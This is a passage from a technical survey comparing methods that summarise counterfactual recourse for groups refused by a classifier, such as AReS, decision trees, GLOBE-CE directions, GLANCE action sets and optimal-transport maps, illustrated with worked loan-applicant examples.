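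The rules have two levels to help readers compare subgroups. A reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper noted that one longer condition could define any subgroup, and the first rule above does apply to the same people as "if savings are 2 and income is 3". But with two levels, a loan manager can restrict the outer level to a feature such as foreign-worker status, and then compare the recourse available to foreign workers with that available to everyone else.

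A person who matches one rule gets that rule's new state as recourse. A person who matches several gets the one with the best success rate in the data, and a person who matches none gets no recourse. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, only 0.5% to 1.5% of people matched more than one rule.

AReS takes the conditions for its rules from the data using frequent-itemset mining, a standard technique that lists every combination of feature values shared by at least a set percentage of the records (1% in these experiments). Unless the user specifies the subgroups, AReS fills all three parts of a rule from this list. Ley and colleagues point out that a list of n combinations gives n³ possible rules to check, so 1,000 combinations give a billion. Most are invalid because their current and new states involve different features.

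Numerical features must be binned before mining. Too few bins make the suggested changes unrealistically coarse, and too many make the mining take too long. Ley and colleagues also expect trouble when a model refuses nearly everyone, because the frequent combinations then mostly describe refused people, and few of them can serve as a new state that leads to approval.

### How AReS scores a summary

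AReS chooses a short list of rules by maximising a weighted sum of four terms:

λ₁(U₁ − failures) + λ₂ × matched + λ₃(U₃ − feature cost) + λ₄(U₄ − feature change)

- *Failures* counts, for each rule, the matching people whom the model would still refuse after the change, and adds these counts up.
- *Matched* is the number of refused people who meet the conditions of at least one rule.
- *Feature cost* adds up, over the rules, a fixed cost for each feature that a rule changes.
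- *Feature change* adds up how far the rules move each feature. A move to the next bin or to another category counts as 1.

The constants U₁, U₃ and U₄ are upper bounds that keep every term non-negative. Three limits keep the summary readable. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju set these at 20 rules, 7 conditions in the "if" parts of a rule, and 10 subgroups.

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants like A and 1,000 like B. All four weights and the feature cost of income are 1. The table leaves out the constants, which are the same for every summary.

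| Income changes, all for savings of 2 | Matched | Failures | Feature cost | Feature change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 998 |
| 3 → 4 and 2 → 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 996 |
| 3 → 4 and 2 → 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1,995 |

The third summary has a rule for everyone, but applicants like B end up with 8 points and the lender still refuses them. Its matched share is 100% and its coverage is 50%. Rawal and Lakkaraju call the matched count "cover", which is easy to mistake for coverage. Their "recourse accuracy" corresponds to coverage.

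With equal weights, the useless rule 2 → 3 gains 1,000 points for matching people and loses 1,000 because its recourse doesn't work for them. If the weight on matching were higher, AReS would gain points by adding rules like this wherever it had no working rule. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that valuing coverage far above correctness can produce spurious recourses. To set the weights, they start all four at 100 and lower them one at a time. They stop when the summary matches less than 95% of a validation sample, when more than 2% of the sample match several rules, or when more than 15% of the recourses fail.

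Both cost terms are summed over rules, so a rule that 1,000 people would have to follow adds no more to the cost than a rule for ten. When the affected population is large, cost has almost no influence on the choice of rules unless its weights are very large. One reviewer asked why AReS needs two cost terms when most earlier work used one. The first reflects how hard the features are to change, and the second reflects how far they move. AReS adds the two separately, so changing a hard feature instead of an easy one adds the same fixed amount to the cost however far the feature moves.

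The fixed costs can come from expert opinion. Experts find it difficult to put a number on how hard it is to raise one's income, but they can say whether it is harder than opening another bank account. AReS turns such comparisons into costs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of deriving a ranking from paired contests. If features i and j have costs βᵢ and βⱼ, then

probability that an expert calls i harder than j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

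If three out of four experts say that income is harder to change than savings, the probability is 0.75 and the costs differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The comparisons determine only this difference, so costs of 1.1 and 0 fit the answers as well as 2.1 and 1. But with the first pair, a rule can change savings at zero cost. The estimation method uses a prior assumption about the costs to set their level, so part of each cost comes from that assumption rather than from the experts.

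Rawal and Lakkaraju drew a random probability for each pair of features instead of testing this step with real experts, so the costs in their results don't measure anyone's effort. A reviewer called the missing evaluation a critical gap.

### What the guarantee covers

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so AReS uses a local search. It begins with the best single rule, then adds, removes or swaps rules as long as the score improves. This kind of search has a proven guarantee if the score is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a larger set of rules than to a smaller set within it. The matched count is submodular. For example, a rule that matches 1,000 people adds 1,000 to an empty summary, but only 400 to one that already matches 600 of them. Adding a given rule always changes each of the other three terms by a fixed amount, so the whole score is submodular.

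With k limits, the search is certain to reach at least this fraction of the best possible score:

1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

Here δ is a small positive number. For three limits, the fraction is about 0.19. It applies to the whole score, including the constants, so it does not guarantee 19% of the achievable coverage. The constant U₁ is the number of refused people times the maximum number of rules, or 20 points per person. A summary with no rules has no failures, so it keeps all of these points. If the weights are equal, matching every refused person would add only one point per person. The empty summary therefore has at least 20/21, or 95%, of the best possible score. For the guarantee to rule it out, the weight on matching would have to be about 87 times the weight on failures.

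Rawal and Lakkaraju derive a second result from the first. If the model offers everyone some recourse, the share of people who get incorrect recourse from AReS is at most 1 minus the guaranteed fraction, or about 81%, which is a very weak limit. The proof also assumes a summary of a single rule and gives the other three terms no weight. With 20 rules, the same steps would allow about 16 failures per person. People who match no rule don't count as failures, so neither result sets a minimum for coverage.

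The argument also has a gap, because the guarantee requires each limit to be a matroid and the limit on subgroups is not one. Rawal and Lakkaraju state that all three limits are matroids. In a matroid, if one permitted set of rules is larger than another, some rule from the larger set can always be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit. Ten rules for ten different subgroups respect the limit of ten subgroups, and so do eleven rules that all belong to an eleventh subgroup, but adding any of the eleven rules to the ten breaks the limit.

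The case for AReS therefore depends on how well its summaries perform in experiments. Ley and colleagues reached a similar view because the polynomial running time that comes with the guarantee is little help in practice when the list of candidate rules is enormous. They call this part of the original work "largely a misdirection of efforts".

### Fast AReS

Ley and colleagues kept the rules but shortened the list of candidates before the search. The resulting version, known as Fast AReS, uses several shortcuts:

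- It drops any combination whose set of features occurs only once in the list, since no second combination could serve as its new state. The valid rules stay exactly the same.
- Alternatively, it takes each subgroup and current state, looks up which other values of the same features occur in the data, and uses those as new states. This gives a different list, which works much better for numerical features.
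- It evaluates only a fixed number of candidates, and can keep just those that raise the coverage of the list so far.
- It sorts the remaining candidates by coverage and passes only the best to the search.

The third shortcut works because the candidate rules overlap so much. On data about German borrowers, a list of 119,708 rules had a combined coverage of 84%. The first few rules evaluated reached that figure in 5 seconds, while evaluating the full list took 300. In Ley and colleagues' count, adding a rule cannot undo the success of an earlier one, so no summary drawn from the full list can have higher coverage than the list itself. A search is therefore not worth starting if the full list covers only 25%.

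These changes cut the search from hours to minutes, but Ley and colleagues set the weights on cost to zero in their tests. They did this because the original method had struggled to reach acceptable coverage in a reasonable time, and because they found that costs were low and varied little. Their results therefore show how quickly AReS can find rules that work, but give less evidence about its ability to find low-cost ones.

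### Trees with one action per leaf

AReS can give a person several rules or none. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* by using a decision tree. Each branching point tests a feature, such as whether income is above 2, and each leaf holds one action for everyone who reaches it. Kanamori and colleagues had in mind an employer who wants to stop staff from leaving. Raising one person's salary may mean changing the pay system for others, so the employer has to plan for many people at once.

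Kanamori and colleagues claim that the tree is transparent, because the path to a leaf gives the reason for the action. They also claim that it is consistent, because each person reaches exactly one leaf, so the reasons never conflict. For example, a rule such as "over 35 and in sales" could not lead to a raise for one employee and a transfer for another.

Both properties follow from the structure of a tree, but they concern only how the tree assigns actions, and an assigned action can still fail to change the prediction. Kanamori and colleagues show a tree for employees at risk of leaving that splits on years in the current role and on overtime. One of its four leaves prescribes ending overtime and raising monthly income by 2,276, which changes the prediction for only 75% of the people in that leaf. The actions in the other three leaves change it for 94% to 100%. The matched share is always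 100% in a tree, so only coverage is worth reporting.

The method looks for the tree with the lowest value of

average of (cost + γ × loss) + λ × number of leaves

Loss is 1 if the action fails for a person and 0 if it works, γ sets how much a failure counts, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. Cost is typically the largest percentile shift among the features that the action changes. Suppose each extra $10,000 of income moves A or B up by 10 percentiles, and γ is 1. A single leaf that raises income by $10,000 scores 0.1 + 0.5 + λ, because the action fails for B. A single leaf that raises it by $20,000 scores 0.2 + λ. A tree that gives each applicant their own smallest change scores 0.15 + 2λ, so the split is worth making only if λ is below 0.05.

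Kanamori and colleagues prove that the best tree has at most (γ + λ)/λ leaves. If doing nothing is an available action, a one-leaf tree that changes nothing has zero cost and at worst fails for everyone, so it scores at most γ + λ. A tree whose leaf penalty alone exceeds that score therefore cannot be the best. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 21 leaves.

The bound applies to the best tree, which the method may not find because it searches for improvements by inserting, deleting and replacing branching tests at random. For each leaf, it then uses integer programming, as Ustun and colleagues did for one person, to choose an action for the whole group. Each action can therefore be the best for its group even if a different division into groups would be better.

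### Regions to aim for

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, which also uses trees, but its rules describe where a person should end up. A rule is a region, such as "income at least 5". It must contain a minimum share of the data, and the model must give the desired decision to a minimum share of the records inside. In their main comparisons, Bewley and colleagues set the first minimum to 2% and the second to 90% or 99%. A *metarule* describes the people for whom a particular rule is best.

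The method works in five main stages:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the model, and treat the region at every branching point and leaf as a possible rule.
2. Keep the regions that meet the second threshold, except those that lie inside a larger one that also meets it.
3. Cut the space of inputs into a grid along the edges of these regions. Everyone in a grid cell has to change the same features to reach a given region.
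4. Find the best rule for one point in each cell, which is then the best for the whole cell.
5. Train a second tree to merge cells with the same best rule into metarules.

The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

number of features to change − share of the data inside the region

The share is never more than 1, so it normally matters only when two rules require the same number of changes. Suppose the lender wants regions where the model approves everyone, such as "income at least 5" and "income at least 4 and savings at least 2". A and B can reach either by changing only their income. If the second region contains more records, T-CREx assigns it to both of them. It assigns the first to people with incomes below 4 and savings below 2, who would have to change two features to reach the second.

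However, if the first region contains more records, A's target is an income of 5 even though 4 would be enough, because T-CREx ignores how far a person has to move. Bewley and colleagues left distance out because it varies continuously, and including it would mean they could no longer guarantee that one rule is the best throughout a rectangular region. In their tests, the distances were still comparable to those of other methods, perhaps because the cost favours large regions, which tend to be closer to everyone.

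A less strict second threshold can also admit rules that don't work for some of the applicants who follow them. Suppose that 90% of people with incomes of 4 or more also have savings of at least 2. "Income at least 4" then qualifies at the 90% level, but an applicant with an income of 3 and no savings who reaches an income of 4 scores only 8. The threshold is checked on people already in the region. The people who would have to move there are those the model refused, and they may differ in the features that the rule leaves out.

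T-CREx separates what a person must change from what must stay the same. Using census data on income, Bewley and colleagues consider an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. The model would probably predict a high income if this person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, as long as their age stayed between 40 and 51 and they worked no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. An auditor can see from the metarules that age alone causes the extra requirement.

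The method cannot exclude impossible changes. One rule for a diabetes model requires a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. Of the 12 test patients assigned to it, six already had low enough glucose and would only have needed to be younger. This helps someone checking how the model treats age, but it gives these six patients no recourse. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and expect that the method could be made to exclude impossible changes without major modifications.

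### Optimal trees

SOGAR, by Chatzis and colleagues, returns to trees with one action per leaf and finds the best ones exactly. Users don't have to decide in advance how much a failure counts relative to cost, because SOGAR produces a Pareto front, as MOC does for one person. Here the front contains every combination of total cost and total loss that no other tree dominates.

Suppose the possible actions are to change nothing, raise income by 1, or raise income by 2. The table gives the lowest total cost for each outcome, first with one action for both applicants and then with a tree that splits on income.

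| | Neither approved | One approved | Both approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One split | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To find the second row, SOGAR solves each side of the split separately. For B, the options it keeps are to change nothing, at cost 0, and to raise income by 2, at cost 2. It drops income +1 because that has a cost and still fails. For A, it keeps the options to change nothing and to raise income by 1. Combining the two lists gives four trees. SOGAR discards the tree that helps only B, at cost 2, because helping only A costs 1 and leaves the same number of people refused. As this example shows, the trees on the front that leave some people without recourse tend to leave out those farthest from approval.

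SOGAR handles deeper trees by dynamic programming. It tries every first split, solves the problem for each of the two resulting groups in the same way with one level fewer, and combines the results. Chatzis and colleagues prove that this yields the complete front for any given maximum depth. The proof relies on both totals being sums over people. If one solution for a group dominates another, it still does after SOGAR adds the same solution for the other group to both, so SOGAR can discard the dominated one early.

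The proof of optimality applies to a specific list of trees and actions. An action can flip a yes-or-no feature, switch a category or move a number by some bins, and it can combine up to three such edits. This gave between about 5,000 and 120,000 actions, depending on the dataset. Trees can split only at the edges of bins. In the main experiments they had at most three levels, and so at most eight groups, each with at least 50 people, or 500 for the largest dataset. "Optimal" means that no tree within these limits does better on the same data, though one with finer bins or a fourth edit per action might.

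Optimality also depends on the measure of cost, which is again the largest percentile shift. An action that raises income by 10 percentiles has the same cost whether or not it also raises savings by 10 percentiles. This favours actions that use all three edits, although most people would find three changes harder than one.

The front is also exact only for the people in the data. Chatzis and colleagues tested the trees built for employees at risk of leaving on records that SOGAR had not used. With cost and loss both scaled from 0 to 1, the results were on average 0.04 away from the original front, so the trees generalised well in that case.

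Before the search starts, SOGAR computes the cost and outcome of every action for every refused person. For census data with about 19,000 refused people and 100,000 actions, that is almost two billion pairs. Chatzis and colleagues warn that larger datasets may exceed the available memory. A user can stop the search early and keep the best trees found so far, but loses the guarantee.

A complete run on the census data produces about 6,000 solutions, too many to read, so the lender still has to decide how many failures it will accept in return for a lower cost. SOGAR lets it compare the options before deciding. With Kanamori and colleagues' method, it would have to decide before the search, by setting γ, and search again if it disliked the result.

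## Summarising recourse for a population with shared actions, directions and maps

For applicants A and B, any single fixed action had either low coverage or unnecessary cost. Rules and trees reduce this problem but make the summary longer. Another option is to give everyone the same kind of change and let its size vary.

### One direction, different distances

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, summarise recourse as a direction in which people can move. Each person's counterfactual is

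x′ = x + kδ

The direction δ is the same for everyone, and k is the smallest size that gets a given person approved. If the lender's direction is "raise income", A needs k = 1 and B needs k = 2, so coverage is 100% and the average k is 1.5. Two separate actions would do equally well for A and B, but the direction also covers every other refused applicant. Someone with no income and no savings, for example, needs k = 5.

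One direction is enough here because the lender's model is linear, so the smallest change under a given distance measure points the same way for everyone and only its length varies. This no longer holds if the approval line is curved or if people differ in what they can change. In those cases, GLOBE-CE can return several directions. Ley and colleagues tested it with one and with three.

To find a direction, the method draws many random changes that all have the same cost, applies each of them to the whole affected population, and keeps the one with the highest coverage. With a cost of 2, the draw for A and B might include these three:

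| Sampled change | Rise in score | Approved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +2 | 4 | A and B | 100% |
| Income +1, savings +1 | 3 | A | 50% |
| Savings +2 | 2 | A | 50% |

GLOBE-CE would keep the first mixture. The cost at which it compares mixtures has to suit the data. At a cost of 0.5, none of these mixtures would get anyone approved, and at a cost of 5, all of them would get both applicants approved, so the method could not rank them. Ley and colleagues used a cost of 2, where changing a numerical feature by a tenth of its range or switching a category costs 1. For each further direction, GLOBE-CE adds the sampled change that increases coverage most.

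The method then scales the direction to a series of sizes (Ley and colleagues suggest 1,000) and records the smallest one that works for each person. For A, half of "income +2" is enough, while B needs all of it. In the experiments, the largest size was five times the sampled change, for a total cost of 10. This equals the whole range of one feature, and Ley and colleagues treat it as the limit of feasible recourse.

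Sampling and scaling use only the model's decisions, so GLOBE-CE is strictly model-agnostic. But with 5,000 refused people and 1,000 sizes, scaling takes five million queries per direction, which is probably too many for an outside auditor.

Trying every size shows how coverage rises with cost, so the lender can see the whole curve before choosing a point on it. AReS, by contrast, requires weights for coverage and cost before the search.

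Ley and colleagues wanted low costs and high coverage mainly to make comparisons between subgroups reliable. Suppose the members of two ethnic groups are equally far from approval, but a search finds "raise income" for one group and "raise savings", which has twice the cost, for the other. The second group then appears to be worse off, although the model treats them alike. Low coverage can also mislead, because the people left out may be those with the highest costs. Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same random changes on both subgroups, so that luck in the sampling doesn't create a difference.

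### What a direction means for a category

A change of job type can't be multiplied the way a $10,000 increase in income can. Models usually store a category as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in the position of the person's category and 0 everywhere else. GLOBE-CE adds kδ to this list and assigns the person to the category with the largest entry.

Take an employment feature with the categories none, temporary and permanent, and a direction of (0.5, 0, 1). A temporary worker has the code (0, 1, 0), which becomes (0.5k, 1, k). The last entry is the largest once k exceeds 1, so the worker's category changes to permanent. A person without a job starts at (1, 0, 0) and moves to (1 + 0.5k, 0, k). This person's category changes to permanent only when k exceeds 2. The direction is therefore equivalent to a sequence of rules:

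- up to k = 1, nobody changes category
- above k = 1, if temporary, then permanent
- above k = 2, if none, then permanent as well

Ley and colleagues prove that this happens for any direction and any number of categories. Let t be the category with the largest entry in δ. A person in another category i moves to t when

k > 1 / (δₜ − δᵢ)

and otherwise stays in i. Nobody moves to a third category, because t gains more than any other. Increasing k therefore only adds rules to the list, and all of them lead to t.

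This allows GLOBE-CE to present a direction as a *cumulative rules chart*. In the chart for a model trained on data about German borrowers, each row adds one rule to those above it:

| Feature | New rule | Newly approved | Their average cost | Total coverage | Overall average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account status | 2 → 4 | 33.5% | 1.00 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| Account status | 3 → 4 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
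| Account status | 1 → 4 | 45.2% | 1.00 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Telephone | 2 → 1 | 2.5% | 1.80 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| Employment | any other → 4 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

The numbers in the rules are category codes. The chart shows that account status decides most cases, since changing it alone gets 81% of the refused borrowers approved. Most of the borrowers approved in the fourth row have to change both their account status and the telephone entry, so their average cost is closer to 2 than to 1. A bank might ask why the telephone entry matters to its model.

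A single direction cannot send people to different categories, whether they start in the same category or in different ones. In the employment example, a person without a job would have to find a permanent one even if the model would also approve them with a temporary one. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot produce rules such as "if A, then B or C". They point out that allowing such rules would not reduce the costs, but their measure assigns every switch of category a cost of 1, whether the new job is permanent or temporary.

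### Choosing at most s actions

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *GLANCE*, return to actions of fixed size, but allow a summary to contain several of them. Each person takes the cheapest action that works for them. For a set of actions G, a person's cost is

r(G, x) = the lowest cost(a, x) among actions a in G that get x approved

The problem is then to choose G so as to

maximise coverage(G) and minimise average r(G, x), subject to G having at most s actions

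Kavouras and colleagues call coverage "effectiveness" and set s to 4 in their main tests. For the lender, the set {income +1, income +2} has 100% coverage at an average cost of 1.5.

The average includes only people who have a working action. Removing "income +2" from the set would lower the average to 1 because B would no longer count, and adding it back would raise the average without making anyone worse off. Anyone comparing two summaries therefore needs both figures.

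A set of this kind also does not specify who should take which action. In a longer version of the paper, Kavouras and colleagues (2024) call such summaries *implicit*. AReS and trees give *explicit* summaries, which include a condition for each action. An implicit summary may be enough for a lender that wants to understand its model, but applicants would have to ask the lender which actions would work for them. The 2024 version includes a tree variant, T-GLANCE, for users who need the conditions.

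### Why the choice is hard

Even if cost doesn't matter and the list of possible actions is short, choosing the best few can be difficult. Here are three actions and the applicants, numbered 1 to 6, whom each would get approved:

| Action | Applicants approved |
|---|---|
| Save more | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Find a guarantor | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ask for a smaller loan | 4, 5, 6 |

Suppose the summary may contain two actions. A greedy method first picks the action that covers the most people, which is saving more. Any second action adds only one more person, for a total of five. The best pair, the guarantor and the smaller loan, covers all six.

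Choosing the s actions that together give recourse to the most people is an instance of *maximum coverage*, the NP-hard problem of choosing s sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing actions is at least as hard. They turn any maximum coverage problem into a recourse problem by treating each element as a refused person and each set as an action, with a model that approves a person after an action exactly when the element is in the set. The s actions with the highest coverage then correspond to the s sets that together contain the most elements, so a fast method for choosing actions would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

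The greedy method is still useful when only coverage matters, because it always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It has no such guarantee for average cost, which can go up or down as the set grows.

The theorem covers the worst case, and its proof uses a model constructed for the purpose. The problem is easy for the lender's linear model, because all the actions worth considering point in the same direction and only their sizes must be chosen. It is also manageable when the list of candidate actions is short. With 100 candidates and s = 4, a computer can check all of the roughly 3.9 million possible sets. In practice, drawing up the list is harder, because the number of possible actions may be infinite.

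Choosing shared actions only from each person's best action can miss actions that work for several people. Kavouras and colleagues illustrate this with a figure of two people. Each person's easiest action doesn't work for the other, and the easiest action that works for both is a compromise between their individual actions.

The same thing happens with a second lender, which approves applicants only if both income and savings are at least 4. Applicant C has an income of 3 and savings of 4, so needs one more unit of income. Applicant D has an income of 4 and savings of 2, so needs two more units of savings. The smallest shared action that gets both approved is "income +1 and savings +2", totalling 3 units. Neither C nor D would choose it alone.

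### How GLANCE builds its set

GLANCE avoids searching all possible actions by working with groups of similar people. It has four steps:

1. Divide the affected population into many small clusters of people with similar features.
2. For the centre of each cluster, generate several different actions with a method for individual counterfactuals, such as DiCE.
3. Merge the two clusters that are closest to each other and pool their actions. Repeat until s clusters remain.
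4. From each remaining cluster's pool, keep the action that gets the most members approved.

Step 3 measures how close two clusters are by adding the distance between their centres to the distance between their average actions. Three clusters of people refused by the second lender show why the distance between actions matters. For simplicity, everyone in a cluster has the same data and each centre has only one action.

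| Cluster | People | Income | Savings | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 3 | 4 | Income +1 |
| Q | 300 | 3 | 8 | Income +1 |
| R | 200 | 4 | 2 | Savings +2 |

If distance is the sum of absolute differences, P and Q are 4 apart in features and 0 apart in actions, for a total of 4. P and R are 3 apart in both, for a total of 6. With s = 2, GLANCE merges P and Q and returns "income +1" and "savings +2", which together cover everyone.

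A method that clustered people only by their features would merge P and R. The best action for the merged cluster is "income +1", which works for the 300 people from P. It is also the best action for Q, so the 200 people in R would have no recourse and coverage would be 75%. Kanamori and colleagues had made a similar objection to clustering. Kavouras and colleagues accept that it applies to clustering by features alone, but not to their own approach.

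Step 4 considers only coverage. In an example from Kavouras and colleagues, GLANCE would choose an action that works for everyone at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1. They left cost out deliberately because it depends on the application, and they point out that people can still pick the lowest-cost final action that works for them. But leaving cost out means that GLANCE returns one set of actions rather than a range of trade-offs between coverage and cost, even though both are objectives of the problem.

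GLANCE can also miss a compromise like the one for the two applicants, because it generates each candidate action for the centre of a single cluster. If C and D were two centres and s were 1, the pool might contain only "income +1" and "savings +2", each of which covers one of them. GLANCE would find the compromise only if step 2 happened to generate it. Generating several varied actions for each centre makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

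### Directions compared with actions

Kavouras and colleagues object that a direction without a size doesn't tell people how much they have to change, such as how far an applicant must raise their income. Once each person is given a size, the direction becomes many separate actions. On data about criminal defendants, one GLOBE-CE summary amounted to 67 actions. Across the datasets and models in the 2024 version, the average number of actions ranged from 1.5 to 545 when there was no limit.

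They also argue that a direction can cost more than a small set of actions. The second lender's applicants illustrate this:

| Summary | Cost for C | Cost for D | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action: income +1 and savings +2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best single direction: 1.41 units of savings per unit of income | 2.41 | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| Two actions: income +1, savings +2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The direction has a slightly lower average cost than the single shared action, but the average cost of the two separate actions is about half as much. Using one size along the direction for both applicants would not help, because both would need D's size, at a cost of 3.41 each.

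This comparison is a little unfair to GLOBE-CE, which can return two directions. "Raise income" and "raise savings" would give C and D the same costs as the two actions. The count of 545 actions also makes a direction seem harder to read than it is. A lender can take in 545 amounts of extra income from one chart, but not 545 unrelated changes.

With a direction, people near the approval line also don't have to do more than necessary, whereas a limit of four actions makes everyone round up to one of four sizes. But a direction alone doesn't tell applicants how much to change, which matters most if the lender publishes the summary as a leaflet. If the lender can look up each applicant's k, it can tell A to earn $10,000 more and B to earn $20,000 more. A direction with a chart of sizes is often more informative for reviewing a model, while a few fixed actions are better suited to a policy that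 staff have to apply without consulting the model.

### Counterfactuals for a chosen group

Other methods find counterfactuals jointly for the members of a group that the user picks, such as the plaintiffs in one lawsuit. *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from global methods such as AReS, which aim to explain all the cases and identify subgroups on their own.

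Group-CF, by Warren and colleagues, first finds a counterfactual for each member of a group and then looks for a change that the members can share. Kavouras and colleagues describe it as aiming for the highest coverage, sometimes at a high recourse cost. The result can serve as a summary of that group, but summarising a whole affected population requires first dividing it into groups, for instance by clustering, and running the method on each.

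Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the task as a problem of locating facilities. A company that builds warehouses wants them close to its customers. Here the refused people are the customers, the counterfactuals are the warehouses, and the cost of changing someone's data is the cost of transport. This lets researchers reuse solvers that already exist for location problems. Carrizosa and colleagues describe four ways to match people with counterfactuals:

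| Arrangement | What the method returns |
|---|---|
| One-for-one | A separate counterfactual for each person |
| Many-for-one | Several counterfactuals for each person, as with DiCE |
| One-for-all | A single counterfactual for the whole group |
| One-for-many | A few counterfactuals, each for part of the group |

Only the last two are short enough to serve as summaries. In the one-for-many arrangement, the solver determines both where the counterfactuals lie and which one each person gets.

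Each of these counterfactuals is a complete profile to aim for, so people who share one may need different actions to reach it. A profile with an income of 4 and savings of 2 suits both A and B, at costs of 1 and 2. But an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 5 scores 9 and needs only $5,000 more income. Matching the shared profile would mean earning $20,000 more and giving up $30,000 of savings. A shared profile is therefore better used as a benchmark than as a list of instructions.

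The one-for-one arrangement returns too much to read, but it can still reveal a pattern if the method links the answers. In one version, Carrizosa and colleagues minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖² + λ₁ × Σ (features changed for person i) + λ₂ × (features changed for anyone)

while requiring the model to give every counterfactual a high enough probability of approval. If one applicant raises income and another raises savings, the last count is 2. If both raise income it is 1. A large λ₂ therefore steers everyone towards the same few features, and the list of those features is a rough summary in itself.

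Carrizosa and colleagues also propose costs that depend on the direction of a change. In one formula, raising a feature by one unit has a cost of 1 + η and lowering it by one unit has a cost of 1 − η. With η = 0.5 for savings, the cost of raising savings by $10,000 would be three times the cost of lowering them by the same amount. All of these formulations require knowledge of the classifier's internal workings, so they are not model-agnostic.

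### Maps that cover new members

If another applicant joins the group, a method that computes a counterfactual for each member has to run again. Valero-Leal and colleagues instead learn a *map*, a formula that turns any member's data into a counterfactual. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The simplest version of their map is

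g(x) = Mx + b

where M is a table of multipliers and b a list of fixed amounts. The method chooses both so that the average squared distance between x and g(x) is as small as possible and the model approves every g(x).

They also limit how much the map can distort the group. For any two members,

(distance before) / k ≤ distance after ≤ K × (distance before)

The lower limit prevents the map from giving everyone nearly the same counterfactual. Valero-Leal and colleagues give the example of house buyers whom a model classifies as ineligible for a type of home. If the nearest counterfactual for all of them is the same affordable house, most of them cannot act on it.

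Suppose that the first lender's applicants can change only their income. The map then multiplies income by one number and adds another. The table shows the best map for A and B as the lower limit becomes stricter:

| Lower limit | New income | Change for A | Change for B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 | +2 | 1.5 |
| At least half the original distance | 0.5 × income + 3 | +1.5 | +2 | 1.75 |
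| The full original distance | income + 2 | +2 | +2 | 2 |

The last row is a shared action, and the first row matches the direction "raise income" for these two applicants. The lender can choose anything in between.

A third applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 1. The first map raises the income to 4 and gives a score of 9, which is too low. The second map gives a score of exactly 10, and the third gives 11. Strict limits push most members well past the approval line, so a newcomer who differs a little is more likely to be approved too. Valero-Leal and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments. A map always provides an answer for a new member, but someone still has to check that answer against the model.

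A map also has far fewer numbers to optimise. With 200 people and 10 features, separate counterfactuals contain 2,000 numbers, while a map with a symmetric M has 65 and one that treats each feature separately has 20. For linear classifiers, Valero-Leal and colleagues prove that finding the best map in either of these forms is a convex problem, so a solver can reliably find the optimum. The problem is not convex for separate counterfactuals with the same two limits on distortion. When the solver did succeed with them, however, the results were better than any map's, because each counterfactual could be adjusted independently.

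Whether a reader could use a map as a summary depends on its form. "New income = half of current income plus $30,000" is readable. A map that mixes features is much harder to follow. For a group of Californian homes that a model classified as cheap, Valero-Leal and colleagues needed a second model, a network diagram, to explain the map that would make them expensive. One of its equations was

new latitude = −0.8 − 0.27 × longitude + 0.83 × latitude + 0.15 × K

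in standardised units, where K is the limit on distortion. On average this moves the homes south. It tells an analyst something about how the classifier uses location, but a homeowner cannot act on it. Valero-Leal and colleagues concede that maps with many features remain difficult for lay readers.

### Changing a whole distribution

A lender may care more about the overall spread of scores than about individual approvals. In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Lei You, Lele Cao and colleagues (2024) start with a target distribution for the model's outputs, then look for an altered dataset that produces roughly those outputs and whose distribution stays close to the original. Their example is a retailer that wants to know how its overall pattern of discounts and product recommendations would have to change for predicted spending to follow a different pattern.

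To compare two sets of outputs, the method sorts both and matches them by rank. If three applicants score 4, 6 and 8 and the target scores are 8, 10 and 12, each pair differs by 4 and the average squared difference is 16. This average is the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure from optimal transport. Inputs have several features and no natural order, so the method projects them onto many random lines, makes the same comparison along each line and averages the results.

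Since a dataset is only a sample, the method also computes confidence limits for both distances. It accepts a solution only if each distance is below a chosen bound with a probability of at least 1 − α/2, which is 97.5% for α = 0.05. The search minimises

(1 − η) × input distance + η × output distance

and adjusts η to balance the two. It follows the model's gradients, so it cannot handle ordinary decision trees.

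The result is a new dataset of the same kind as the original. A reader can compare the two with charts and see, for example, that the lowest incomes would have to rise while the highest could stay the same. This summarises the population but doesn't give anyone in it recourse. In the example with three scores, the target leaves one applicant below the approval line but doesn't determine which one. The distance between the datasets also ignores which data belong to which person. If A and B exchanged all their data, the distribution would stay the same and the distance would be zero.

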